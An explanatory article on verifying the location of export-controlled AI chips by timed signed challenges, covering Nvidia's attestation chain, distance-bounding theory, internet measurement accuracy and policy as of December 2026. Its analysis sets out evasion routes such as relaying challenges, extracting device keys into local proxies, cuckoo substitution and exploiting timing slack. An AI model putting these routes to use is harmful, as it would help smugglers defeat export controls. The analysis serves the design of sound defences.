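# Spoofing and circumvention of chip location verification

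## How chip location verification works and who would try to defeat it

Chip location verification means checking by technical means that a computer chip is where its owner says it is. The chips at issue are the processors that train and run large AI models, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts their export to China and several other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces those rules, has little ability to track a chip after it leaves the exporter, so a chip lawfully sold to a data centre in Malaysia can end up in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*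 (2026).

The leading proposal for verifying a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Brass and Aarne set it out in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and later proposals build on their account.

### A challenge, a signature and a clock

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip runs in Malaysia. A landmark server, whose location is known, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number the server has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time (RTT), the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply. Since a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, the RTT gives a delay bound, the greatest possible distance between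 the landmark and the responder. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

The random number has to be new each time, or the owner could record one valid reply and replay it indefinitely. The signature has to come from a key that no other device holds, or any computer in Malaysia could answer for the chip. The landmark has to time the exchange with its own clock. IAPS describes a variant in which the chip starts the exchange by sending the current time, but a verifier who relied on that time would be trusting a clock that the suspected party controls.

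Export control only requires showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which IAPS distinguishes from the more general problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere. If a chip's reply reaches a landmark well inside permitted territory quickly enough, it shows that the chip is not in a forbidden country without revealing the chip's street or building. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because distance, network congestion and indirect routing can all cause delay.

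To judge a reply, the verifier also has to know where the chip should be. This requires a registry of each chip's identity, owner and expected location, which BIS does not yet keep. Its licence applications and export filings list quantities and end users, but, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), these show cumulative shipments, not the current inventory of any site. Nvidia also sells through server builders, distributors and a diffuse network of resellers, so a registry entry can go out of date at every resale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends that a single body remain responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes owners.

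With a registry, a smuggler has to imitate a particular site for every chip at every check, rather than just make each chip appear to be somewhere outside China. IAPS expects that this would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state actors.

Location verification cannot detect some kinds of diversion. A chip must be powered on and networked to answer a challenge, so the method gives no information about chips in a crate or a warehouse, a gap that Avellar and Grunewald stress. It also gives no information about who is using a chip. For example, a Chinese company can rent time on chips that never leave Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued separate rules against this in November 2026, as Martin describes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

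### Why satellite positioning and internet addresses will not do

Satellite positioning is far more precise than delay-based methods. IAPS puts its accuracy at roughly 3 to 100 metres, against 10 to 1,000 kilometres for the latter. But its signals come from distant satellites and seldom get through the walls and metal of a data centre. The encrypted frequencies belong to the military, and the ordinary civilian signal is unencrypted, so anyone with a transmitter can send a stronger false one. IAPS cites a 2018 demonstration that used about $200 of equipment, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing a problem. Prototype receivers can resist such spoofing, but they typically need extra antennas or gyroscopes, which an AI chip has no room for.

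An internet address is even weaker evidence of location. Databases link addresses to places, but a virtual private network or other proxy makes traffic appear to come from an address in whatever country its user picks. Visible wifi networks and phone masts are also weak evidence, because an evader can imitate them with cheap radio equipment; IAPS mentions a demonstration that cost one researcher less than $120. In all these cases, the chip or the software around it works out a position from signals that the chip's owner can fake. Timing differs in that the owner can always delay a reply, but can speed it up only to the limit set by distance and the speed of light.

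### Nvidia's identity chain

The signature in the reply depends on attestation, a signed statement by which a device proves its identity and what software it runs. Nvidia built attestation into its data-centre GPUs for confidential computing, a feature introduced with the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. Confidential computing lets customers process private data on a cloud company's machines without having to trust that company, but they first want proof that the GPU is genuine. Nvidia has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They instrumented the public parts of Nvidia's driver code, intercepted communication between the software and an H100, and checked their findings against Nvidia's patents.

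At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret number, the device key, into fuses on each GPU, where it stays for the life of the chip. Evidence from Gu and colleagues indicates that only one component, a small security processor called SEC2, has access to it.

When the GPU starts, it goes through secure boot, which lets each piece of software run only if it has a valid signature. This includes the firmware, the low-level software on the chip's own control processors. The GPU also measures specific firmware by computing cryptographic fingerprints that change if the firmware changes. It combines these measurements with the fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports that go to a verifier. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

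A verifier still needs grounds for believing that the signature came from a real Nvidia chip, and five certificates supply them. Each is a signed statement that vouches for a key:

- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key, with which anyone can check the chip's signatures. The device key signs this certificate.
- The device identity certificate marks the individual GPU as an authentic Nvidia product. Nvidia's provisioning authority signs it; provisioning is the manufacturer's process of giving each chip its key and certificate.
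- The provisioner certificate, the model certificate and the root certificate connect that authority to Nvidia's root authority, which signs its own certificate because nothing stands above it.

The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, while the Nvidia driver, which runs on the host computer, supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. A tampered driver could in principle present a counterfeit set, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then checks with an Nvidia online service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. If the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares them with reference values from Nvidia. If any record doesn't match, the verifier determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

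The location comes only from timing the signed response, which any device with the key can produce. A landmark therefore locates the key, and we can infer that the chip is in the same place only if the key cannot leave the chip.

### The computer in between

A GPU sits in a server and reaches the internet only through the host, the ordinary computer whose central processor (CPU) runs the operating system, the Nvidia driver and the network software. A challenge from a landmark reaches the host's network card first. The host's software then passes it to the GPU, collects the signed reply and sends it back.

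The chip's owner, who may be the evader, also owns the host. The host's software can delay a challenge, drop it or forward it to another machine, but it cannot forge the signature. Each step on the host also takes time unrelated to distance, and the landmark's time limit has to allow for this to avoid false alarms. This allowance is part of the timing slack, which is the permitted response time beyond what the signal needs to travel to the chip's claimed location and back. An evader can use that slack to cover extra distance.

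Confidential computing is already designed for a hostile host. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the host's start-up firmware and operating system, load other firmware onto the GPU, or remove the card from the machine. The model does not guarantee that the GPU will remain available, and it excludes sophisticated physical attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the circuits, which the researchers call difficult and likely to ruin the chip. These exclusions are sensible for a bank that rents GPUs from a cloud company. They matter more in export control, because a smuggler owns the hardware, can take as long as needed, and may have enough chips, perhaps thousands, to ruin a few for practice.

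### Where the chain could break

IAPS divides attacks into blocking, where the chip stops reporting, and spoofing, where it appears to be somewhere else. For example, a Russian company might run a chip in the exclave of Kaliningrad and make it appear to be in Gdansk, about 100 kilometres away in Poland. An evader could attack any of seven links.

- Timing comes first, because it blocks the most obvious trick, the relay attack: a computer at the declared site forwards each challenge to the smuggled chip abroad and passes the reply off as local. The detour lengthens the round trip. An evader can try to hide it inside the timing slack, for instance by leasing dark fibre, private optical cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet.
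- The landmarks are computers too. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls one can falsify the travel times directly and has no need to tamper with the network.
- Contact can simply end. An owner can unplug a chip from the internet, and so can an honest operator whose data centre works offline for security. The verifier has to fix a check-in interval, the longest time a chip may go without proving its location, and decide what follows when a chip misses it.
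- The device key might come out of the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, start from the possibility that someone with physical access could extract the keys. The key could then stay in Malaysia and answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in China.
- Firmware decides when and for whom the chip signs. Anyone who got altered firmware past secure boot might not need to extract the key at all.
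- The manufacturer issues the keys, signs the firmware and vouches for both. A thief or a dishonest employee with access to those signing systems could produce identities that pass every check.
- The last link is the match between the physical chip and its record. Avellar and Grunewald describe serial-number swapping, in which someone strips the identifier from one chip and fixes it to another. Inspectors who read labels are exposed to this. A cryptographic check is not, provided that whoever made the registry entry tied the right key to the right chip.

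Timing measurements can't detect several of these attacks. A stolen key used in the right country produces genuine response times, as does a chip with a falsified registry entry. The system's security therefore depends on components designed for other purposes and on a registry that does not yet exist.

### Three classes of attacker

How much any of this matters depends on the attacker. Brass and Aarne rank attackers in three classes, based on their resources and how much they fear discovery. They take these classes from earlier work on governable chips by Aarne, Fist and Withers.

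| Class | Resources | Attitude to discovery | Examples in IAPS | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little on attacks | Very averse | American technology companies | Basic security |
| Covertly adversarial | Willing to spend substantial sums | Wants to avoid it | International shell companies; firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
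| Openly adversarial | Willing to spend very large sums | Indifferent | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Provably secure software or hardware |

IAPS argues that even satellite positioning would probably be enough for a minimally adversarial company, since the company has little to gain from cheating and a good deal to lose. Export control mostly deals with the covertly adversarial class. The older research is of limited help there because academics developed most delay-based schemes to catch cloud companies that quietly move customers' data abroad to save money, and IAPS places those companies in the minimal class.

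The ranking assumes that adversaries with more money also care less about being discovered, which may not be true in smuggling. A shell company that has already resold its chips and been paid has little to lose when the first check fails, so it cares as little about discovery as a hostile state does, on a much smaller budget. Against such a company, fast detection probably matters more than strong cryptography.

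### Where matters stand in December 2026

Nvidia runs an early version of such a system. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that customers could choose to install. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the service estimates a chip's location from communication delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Martin reports that, by Nvidia's count, it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. While installation was voluntary, that figure could not show how well the system resists evasion, because smugglers were unlikely to install it.

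In early November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region must join an Nvidia monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider expansion of its compliance programmes. It will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, and will keep sending people to customers' sites to check that products are still there. Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes. The announced terms do not seem to cover a front company that buys servers from a reseller and does not present itself as a neocloud.

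Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require exporters to fit "chip security mechanisms" to high-performance AI chips in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, and to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives responding in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which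 cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

House and Senate leaders have since agreed to attach the bill, with two other chip bills, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 5 December, the bill is not yet law.

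If the bill passes, exporters may be able to verify a chip's location without using landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald quote the bill as calling for location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept facility inspections or companies' own assurances as well as timed signals. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents on-site audits as the option for data centres that stay offline. To evade checks that don't use timing, someone would have to deceive an inspector or give a false assurance.

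There is little direct evidence on how well the timed method would resist evasion. Avellar and Grunewald call it novel because export-control authorities do not yet use it, although a rudimentary prototype has worked on H100 chips. There is no public record of an attack on a large deployed system of this kind. Smugglers have had no timed check to beat, and any who did beat one would have good reason to keep quiet. Nvidia's design is also closed enough that Gu and colleagues found a company talk and company patents naming different processors as the one that performs attestation. Any estimate of how hard evasion would be therefore has to come from related evidence: measurements of ordinary internet traffic, laboratory attacks on comparable security hardware, older locks on other devices, and the methods of smugglers who had only human inspectors to fool.

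## Theory: what response times can and cannot prove

Physics rules out some attacks on location verification regardless of the attacker's budget, but others succeed no matter how accurate the landmark's clock is. Some arithmetic and a few results from cryptography are enough to distinguish the two.

### The delay bound

A challenge and its reply between them cover the distance from landmark to responder twice. If signals travel at speed *v*, the responder's distance *d* must satisfy

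*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

IAPS takes *v* as about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. Each millisecond of RTT therefore allows a distance of up to 100 km by fibre, or 150 km at vacuum speed. The fibre figure is realistic for internet traffic, but an evader might use radio or a satellite link, so only the vacuum figure gives a maximum distance that holds for any type of link.

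The inequality counts all the elapsed time as travel, although the device spends some of it preparing its reply. In the lecture slides *Distance-bounding protocols*, Kuhn, Hancke and colleagues subtract this processing time from the RTT before converting the rest to distance. That tightens the bound, but it is safe only if nobody can prepare the reply faster than the verifier assumes.

Suppose a chip's owner has declared that it is in a data centre in Singapore, 20 km of cable from a landmark, but it is actually running in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The challenge and reply must travel 5,200 km in total, which takes 26 ms in fibre and just over 17 ms at vacuum speed, even if the chip signs instantly. From the declared site, the round trip would take 0.2 ms in fibre. If the landmark accepts only replies that arrive within 5 ms, the responder must be within 500 km if the signal travels through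 fibre, or 750 km if it travels at vacuum speed. That rules out Shenzhen but not Kuala Lumpur. With a limit of 30 ms, the chip in Shenzhen could pass without any trickery.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, applied the bound to a rented Nvidia B200 by having public measurement probes around the world time connections to the machine. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which puts the machine within 79 km of that probe. One of the 169 probes that got an answer reported a sub-millisecond reply, although its registered position was so far away that the signal would have had to travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay attributed this to an error in the probe's registered position and discarded the reading. The bound therefore depends on each probe having an accurate clock and a correctly recorded position.

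Because a host can always delay a reply, Alpay and Alpay call the RTT "one-sided evidence". In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think this need not be a problem for a regulator, who can assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless the measurements rule that out. Adding delay then doesn't help an evader, who has to reduce it instead. Private fibre can remove some of the delay of ordinary internet routes, but no link can make the round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen in under 17 ms.

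### Distance bounding and its frauds

Cryptographers worked on this problem for bank cards and door keys long before anyone wanted to track AI chips. Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced distance bounding in 1993. In a distance-bounding protocol, a verifier checks the identity of a device, called the prover, and determines the maximum distance it could be from the verifier.

Kuhn and colleagues outline the original protocol. The prover picks a string of random bits and commits to it, which fixes the string so it can't be changed later but doesn't reveal it yet. The verifier then sends its own random bits one at a time. The prover answers each one immediately, with a 1 if it differs from the corresponding bit in the prover's string and a 0 if the two are the same. After these rounds, the prover reveals its string and signs the verifier's bits. Nearly all of the measured delay is travel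 time, because comparing two bits takes almost no time and the slow signing happens after the timing ends. Anyone who answers before the verifier's bit arrives has to guess and will be right half the time, so the chance of guessing all of 64 rounds correctly is one in 2<sup>64</sup>.

The protocol's purpose was to stop relays, but researchers distinguish several kinds of cheating.

In distance fraud, a device's owner makes the device seem closer than it is by sending answers before the challenges arrive. Unpredictable challenges prevent this, including for AI chips, because nobody can sign a random number before receiving it.

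In mafia fraud, which Yvo Desmedt described in 1988, the cheats relay messages to and from an honest device without its owner's knowledge. Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch built a working version for British chip-and-PIN cards in 2007. While a diner pays $20 by card at a doctored restaurant terminal, an accomplice puts a fake card into a jeweller's terminal to buy a $2,000 ring. The two ends exchange messages by mobile phone, so the diner's real card answers the jeweller's challenges. The equipment cost less than $500, and the attack worked against the live system because card terminals tolerated delays of many seconds. Drimer and Murdoch then used a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn to build a distance-bounding defence for the wired card interface, and reached a bound of 3.75 metres.

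In terrorist fraud, also described by Desmedt, the distant prover helps an accomplice near the verifier but does not hand over its long-term key. Brands and Chaum's protocol does not prevent this, because the prover can tell the accomplice its committed bits in advance, let the accomplice answer the fast rounds on time, and supply the signature afterwards. They left the problem open, and Bussard and Bagga extended the protocol to cover it in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2004). Defences of this type generally arrange the fast answers so that an accomplice who could give all of them would also learn the long-term key, which the prover is assumed to want to keep secret.

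Chip smuggling fits these categories awkwardly, because the GPU may follow the protocol while its owner tries to cheat. A GPU with intact firmware signs any valid challenge that its host passes on. A smuggler who forwards challenges to it therefore commits mafia fraud, with the GPU in the role of the diner's card. Distance fraud and terrorist fraud need a GPU that breaks the protocol, which means altered firmware or an extracted key. The usual defence against terrorist fraud would do little here, because the key protects nothing that the smuggler owns, and a smuggler who had it would willingly share it with an accomplice.

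### Landmarks cannot replace a secret

Adding landmarks, wherever they are placed, cannot make up for a weak key, as Chandran, Goyal and colleagues showed in *Position Based Cryptography* in 2009. In their model, any number of verifiers surround a claimed position. The verifiers can coordinate in secret, send messages at chosen times and in chosen directions, and record when each answer arrives. Several cheats work together, none of them at the claimed position. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved that no protocol lets the verifiers tell this group from an honest device.

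The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line. Picture landmarks A and B 600 km apart, and a claimed position halfway between them. At vacuum speed, a message from either landmark takes 1 ms to reach that position, so an honest device's answer is back after 2 ms. Now put one cheat midway between A and the claimed position and another midway between B and the claimed position. Each is 150 km from its landmark, and they are 300 km apart. Both landmarks send their part of a challenge at the same moment:

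- At 0.5 ms, each cheat receives the part from its own side and sends a copy to the other cheat.
- At 1.5 ms, the copies arrive. Both cheats now hold the whole challenge and can work out the answer.
- At 2 ms, each cheat's answer reaches the nearer landmark, exactly when the honest device's answer would have.

The cheats get the full challenge half a millisecond later than an honest device would, but their answers have half a millisecond less to travel. Chandran and colleagues extend this to three dimensions by drawing a sphere around the claimed position, small enough that every verifier is outside it, and placing a cheat where the line from each verifier to the claimed position crosses the surface. Each cheat delays the messages it passes on so that the whole group has them at the same moment. The attack needs at most one cheat per verifier. Stronger encryption doesn't help, because the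 cheats run the honest device's own program slightly late and don't have to break any encryption.

The proof rests on the generous assumptions that the cheats have a hidden light-speed channel and compute as fast as the honest device. Above all, it assumes that position is the honest device's only credential, so the device holds no secret that the cheats lack. Chandran and colleagues point out that verifiers can get around the problem of cloned devices by first giving every prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. AI chip proposals use this approach.

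Other solutions exist in theory. Chandran and colleagues prove that a scheme is secure if the verifiers broadcast more random data than the adversaries can store, timed so that the necessary pieces meet only at the claimed position. This requires radio-like broadcasts, so it doesn't work for a server connected by cable. *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification*, a 2021 paper, notes that all known non-quantum protocols that withstand several adversaries make hardware assumptions. Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) that adversaries who share enough quantum entanglement can defeat any scheme that uses quantum communication.

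A smuggler does not need an attack this elaborate. The theorem assumes that the cheats are away from the claimed position, but a smuggler can rent a rack in the declared data centre and put a proxy chip exactly where the real one should be. For defenders, the theorem implies that adding or moving landmarks will not restore the system's security once an evader has copied the key.

### The cuckoo attack

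Attestation has a related problem. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* described it in 2008 for ordinary computers. Many of these contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs statements about the software the computer is running. Suppose someone queries the TPM of the computer in front of them to find out whether it is safe to use. Malware on that computer can intercept the query and forward it to the attacker's own machine, which has a genuine TPM. The reply has a valid signature and accurately reports clean software, but it describes the attacker's machine instead of the one being checked.

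Parno called this a cuckoo attack. It works because the manufacturer's certificate shows only that the key belongs to some TPM, and users have no independent way to know which key belongs to their machine. Attestation alone cannot detect the substitution. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink et al., 2011) also stresses this and proposes checking that the TPM is physically close.

The same thing could happen with GPUs. Nvidia's certificates show that a genuine Nvidia product signed the reply. If the verifier would accept any H100, an owner could send the declared one to Shenzhen and use another H100 in Singapore to answer. As one remedy, Parno considers giving the user the right public key through a channel that the attacker doesn't control, such as a barcode that the manufacturer attaches to the case. A registry that records each chip's public key would do this for export control.

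Parno also considers disconnecting the suspect computer from the network so that the malware can't reach the attacker's machine, but finds that this isn't enough. The attacker owns the remote TPM and can take it apart to extract its private key. The malware can then use the key to imitate the TPM locally, without a relay or any extra delay.

### Three kinds of proxy

What an evader can achieve with a proxy in Singapore depends on what the proxy holds.

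An ordinary computer without the signing key can only forward the challenge to Shenzhen to be signed. The computer receives the challenge within a fraction of a millisecond, but the detour takes at least 17 ms, so it always fails a 5 ms limit, even with better equipment. IAPS similarly notes in an implementation memo that proxies and virtual private networks usually add delay, which widens the area where a chip might be and doesn't help its owner place it in a permitted country.

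A genuine chip can sign on time, but only for itself. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 chips in Singapore, keeps 100 there and ships the other 900 to Shenzhen. When the landmark challenges one of the missing chips, any of the remaining 100 can reply in under 5 ms, but the signature will not match the registry's public key for the missing chip. The owner can therefore use the remaining chips to answer for the missing ones only if the verifier accepts a valid signature from any Nvidia GPU. Researchers have exploited this kind of gap in the laboratory, using a borrowed GPU's attestation.

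O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which the owner reads a chip's private key and loads it onto another device that can run the same protocol. This proxy then answers in place of the chip, which is elsewhere. It passes every check the landmark can make, because the challenge is fresh, the signature is valid and the reply did come from nearby. A stricter time limit would not help, because the proxy is at the declared site and may sign faster than a GPU does. The landmark also would not detect two devices using the same identity, because the smuggled chip does not need to contact it.

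The evader still has to extract a separate key for each of the 900 missing chips, though a single server could probably then answer for all of them. A copied device key would keep working after firmware updates, but a copied attestation key would become useless once the verifier required a newer version, because the attestation key changes with the firmware.

The scheme's security therefore depends on whether keys stay where the manufacturer put them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for secure hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, takes a similar view. It says that location verification needs only a device that can reliably attest to its own identity, but that physical protection against key extraction would make verification "much more trustworthy" than a version built on existing chips.

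### Timing slack

The forwarding proxy fails only if the time limit is tight. In the Singapore example, the round trip to an honest chip takes 0.2 ms of the permitted 5 ms, which leaves 4.8 ms of timing slack. Each millisecond of slack lets the real chip be another 100 km away by fibre. The verifier can't reduce the slack to zero, because an honest chip also needs time to sign, and that time varies.

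Variation in signing time weakens the test more than the signing time itself. If a GPU takes anywhere from 10 to 40 ms to sign, depending on its other work, the landmark has to allow 40 ms plus travel time to avoid failing honest owners. A chip in Shenzhen that happens to sign in 10 ms can then reply within 36 ms by fibre and pass. If signing always took exactly 40 ms, the same chip would need 66 ms and would fail, unless someone could speed up the signing.

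Repeating the measurement allows a lower time limit. The IAPS memo proposes that each landmark take a series of measurements, typically 20, and keep the shortest. An honest chip then has to sign quickly only once in 20 tries, so the limit could drop to perhaps 15 ms. The chip in Shenzhen also gets 20 tries, but even its fastest response takes 36 ms.

Some devices are too slow for distance bounding to be of much use. When Parno considered using it against the cuckoo attack, TPMs took half a second or more to sign, and the time varied considerably between brands and on a single TPM. A signal at light speed could circle the Earth about four times while an average TPM signed. Parno concluded that distance bounding was infeasible with that hardware.

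The same difficulty affects a proposed replacement for keys. Tee and Happel want to identify a GPU by a fingerprint, a pattern in its behaviour that comes from tiny manufacturing differences and would be hard for an evader to copy. The GPU computes its fingerprint afresh for each challenge, which takes about 2.9 seconds. An evader who could make the computation 1% faster, by overclocking the chip or writing better code, would gain 29 ms, more than the 26 ms round trip from Shenzhen. Tee and Happel say their scheme is secure only if an adversary cannot speed up the computation.

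Brands and Chaum's approach keeps the slow signature out of the timed exchange by collecting the quick answers first. Commercial contactless cards already work in a similar way. Kuhn and colleagues examined one whose specification sets a gap of 1.7 ms between challenge and response, though the card needs only 1.6 ms. They put the total slack at 0.1 to 0.2 ms, which leaves about 15 km of uncertainty. That is poor for a card that should be within centimetres of its reader, but it would be excellent for export control if a GPU could do the same.

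### When the host answers for the GPU

Signing after the timed exchange is safe only if the component that responds during the exchange also produces the signature. This is hard to guarantee with a GPU. According to the IAPS memo, most AI accelerators cannot run the verification protocol themselves, so the host's CPU runs it.

Suppose a landmark first authenticates the GPU over an encrypted connection, with no time limit, and then sends a series of pings to measure the delay. Avellar and Grunewald define pings as empty messages, which contain nothing for the GPU to sign. The owner could leave the host in Singapore and move the GPU to Shenzhen. During authentication, the host would send the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which might take 50 ms but would still pass. The host would then answer the pings itself in under a millisecond. The landmark would receive a genuine signature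 from the GPU but measure the delay to the host, 2,600 km away from it.

The IAPS memo tries to prevent this by requiring that the CPU relay only messages the GPU has signed and be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. The first condition helps only if the GPU signs during the timed exchange, which brings back the slack from signing. The second is hard to enforce against an owner who controls the host. The memo also notes that newer products combine the CPU and GPU in one component, which limits how far apart they can be.

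TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report before the release of Nvidia's own tool, described the tool as an agent that customers install. Such an agent runs on the host, so here too the measurement gives the distance to the host rather than to the GPU, unless the GPU has to sign within the timed exchange.

Alpay and Alpay's test has this weakness too, although they present it as an answer to relay attacks. They combine a fingerprint of the GPU with network timings in one certificate, and argue that the fingerprint ties the timings to a particular chip. But the B200 machine did not respond to ordinary pings, so they timed connections to an open network port. The host, or other network equipment in front of the GPU, answered those connections. The certificate's cryptographic hashes show that nobody altered the records afterwards, but not that the GPU with that fingerprint was in the same building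 as the port.

Reversing the roles would not solve this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a variant in which the device contacts the landmark, measures the delay itself and attests only that it is in a permitted area. This is better for privacy, but it relies on a clock in the owner's possession. If the owner could make that clock run at half speed, every distance would appear to halve.

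Response times locate whatever answers the challenge, which may not be the hardware doing the computation. Even when an H100 signs within the time limit, the landmark has measured the distance only to the chip's security processor, not to the circuits that train AI models.

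## Internet measurements: accuracy, false alarms and manipulated delays

On the public internet, congestion and indirect routes usually make the delay bound far too loose. IAPS describes a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. It also found an average RTT of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. By fibre, an RTT of 356 ms allows a distance of up to 35,600 km, so it cannot rule out any location on Earth, where no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

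### The Japan and China case study

Internet measurements are more useful in better-connected places. IAPS used real ping times between data centres to work through a hypothetical case. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and either installs it in central Tokyo or resells it to a restricted Chinese company, which runs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

| | Chip in Tokyo | Chip in Shanghai |
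|---|---|---|
| Approximate true distance from Osaka | 400 km | 1,360 km |
| One-way time | 4.665 ms | 24.24 ms |
| Greatest possible distance by fibre | 933 km | 4,848 km |
| Conclusion in IAPS | Implausible that the chip is in China | China cannot be ruled out |

The bound overstates the distance to Tokyo by a factor of 2.3 and the distance to Shanghai by 3.6. The chip still passes on the Tokyo reading, but with less margin than the table suggests. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal could travel 1,400 km in 4.665 ms, just far enough to reach Shanghai. A link that fast and straight is hard to imagine in practice, since even a satellite connection has to go up and back down. The circle drawn using the speed of light in fibre also reaches North Korea, but IAPS dismisses that location because it is so poorly connected to the rest of the internet.

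IAPS warns that honest chips would often fail if the verifier used the speed of light in a vacuum. After some experimentation with real ping times, it suggests that this could happen in more than half of cases. This is a rough estimate, and IAPS does not describe the landmarks it used. The failure rate would depend heavily on their locations, because a signal crosses much less of the network between a landmark and a chip 20 km away than one 400 km away.

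### How precisely timing can place a machine

Many systems go beyond the bound and estimate a machine's location by combining readings from several directions. In *VerLoc*, Kohls and Diaz (2021) had the servers in a network time one another, with each server measured against 40 to 80 others. On Nym, a privacy network with 3,460 servers running the software, the median error was 60 km. In simulations of a harder setting, the median error was 103 km and the system named the right country 92% of the time. Those results assume that every server is honest. For export control, the country matters more than the exact location, and naming the wrong country 8% of the time would be a serious problem if each mistake led to an investigation.

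Landmark density explains much of the difference between good and bad results. When Alpay and Alpay tested their rented B200 in June 2026, 168 public probes placed the machine within 44 km of its declared data centre, and the test rejected all 11 false locations. Measurements placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip with fewer probes nearby, within 270 km of its declared site. An earlier attempt used only 30 responding landmarks to test a machine supposedly in Sofia, and its tightest bound was 3,168 km. It ruled out New York and Tokyo but accepted Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia.

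The false locations in that earlier attempt were scattered around the world. It is much easier to reject a claim that a machine in Bulgaria is in Sydney than to tell whether a machine is in Gdansk or Kaliningrad.

There is less evidence for systems in which the GPU itself has to sign. Avellar and Grunewald mention the successful H100 prototype but give no timings or error rates for it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that Nvidia's own software achieves an accuracy "comparable to other internet-based services", which could mean locating a chip to within a metropolitan area or half a continent. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues still listed as open questions how accurate the method can be in and around the countries under export controls, and whether it would scale to millions of chips.

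The IAPS implementation memo relies on results from Europe, with 80 landmarks, and the United States, with 450. The memo says that accuracy in permitted countries still needs testing. Tests in Singapore and Malaysia would be more informative than tests in Europe or the United States.

### Adding delay

The research described so far assumes that a machine replies as fast as it can. In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues tested what happens when a machine delays its replies. They attacked constraint-based geolocation, in which landmarks first ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance in their part of the network. The system then draws a circle around each landmark, sized so that it should contain the target, and estimates the target's position as the centre of the area where all the circles overlap. An evader who delays replies makes the circles larger.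 Delaying replies to some landmarks more than others also shifts the overlap, and therefore the estimated position.

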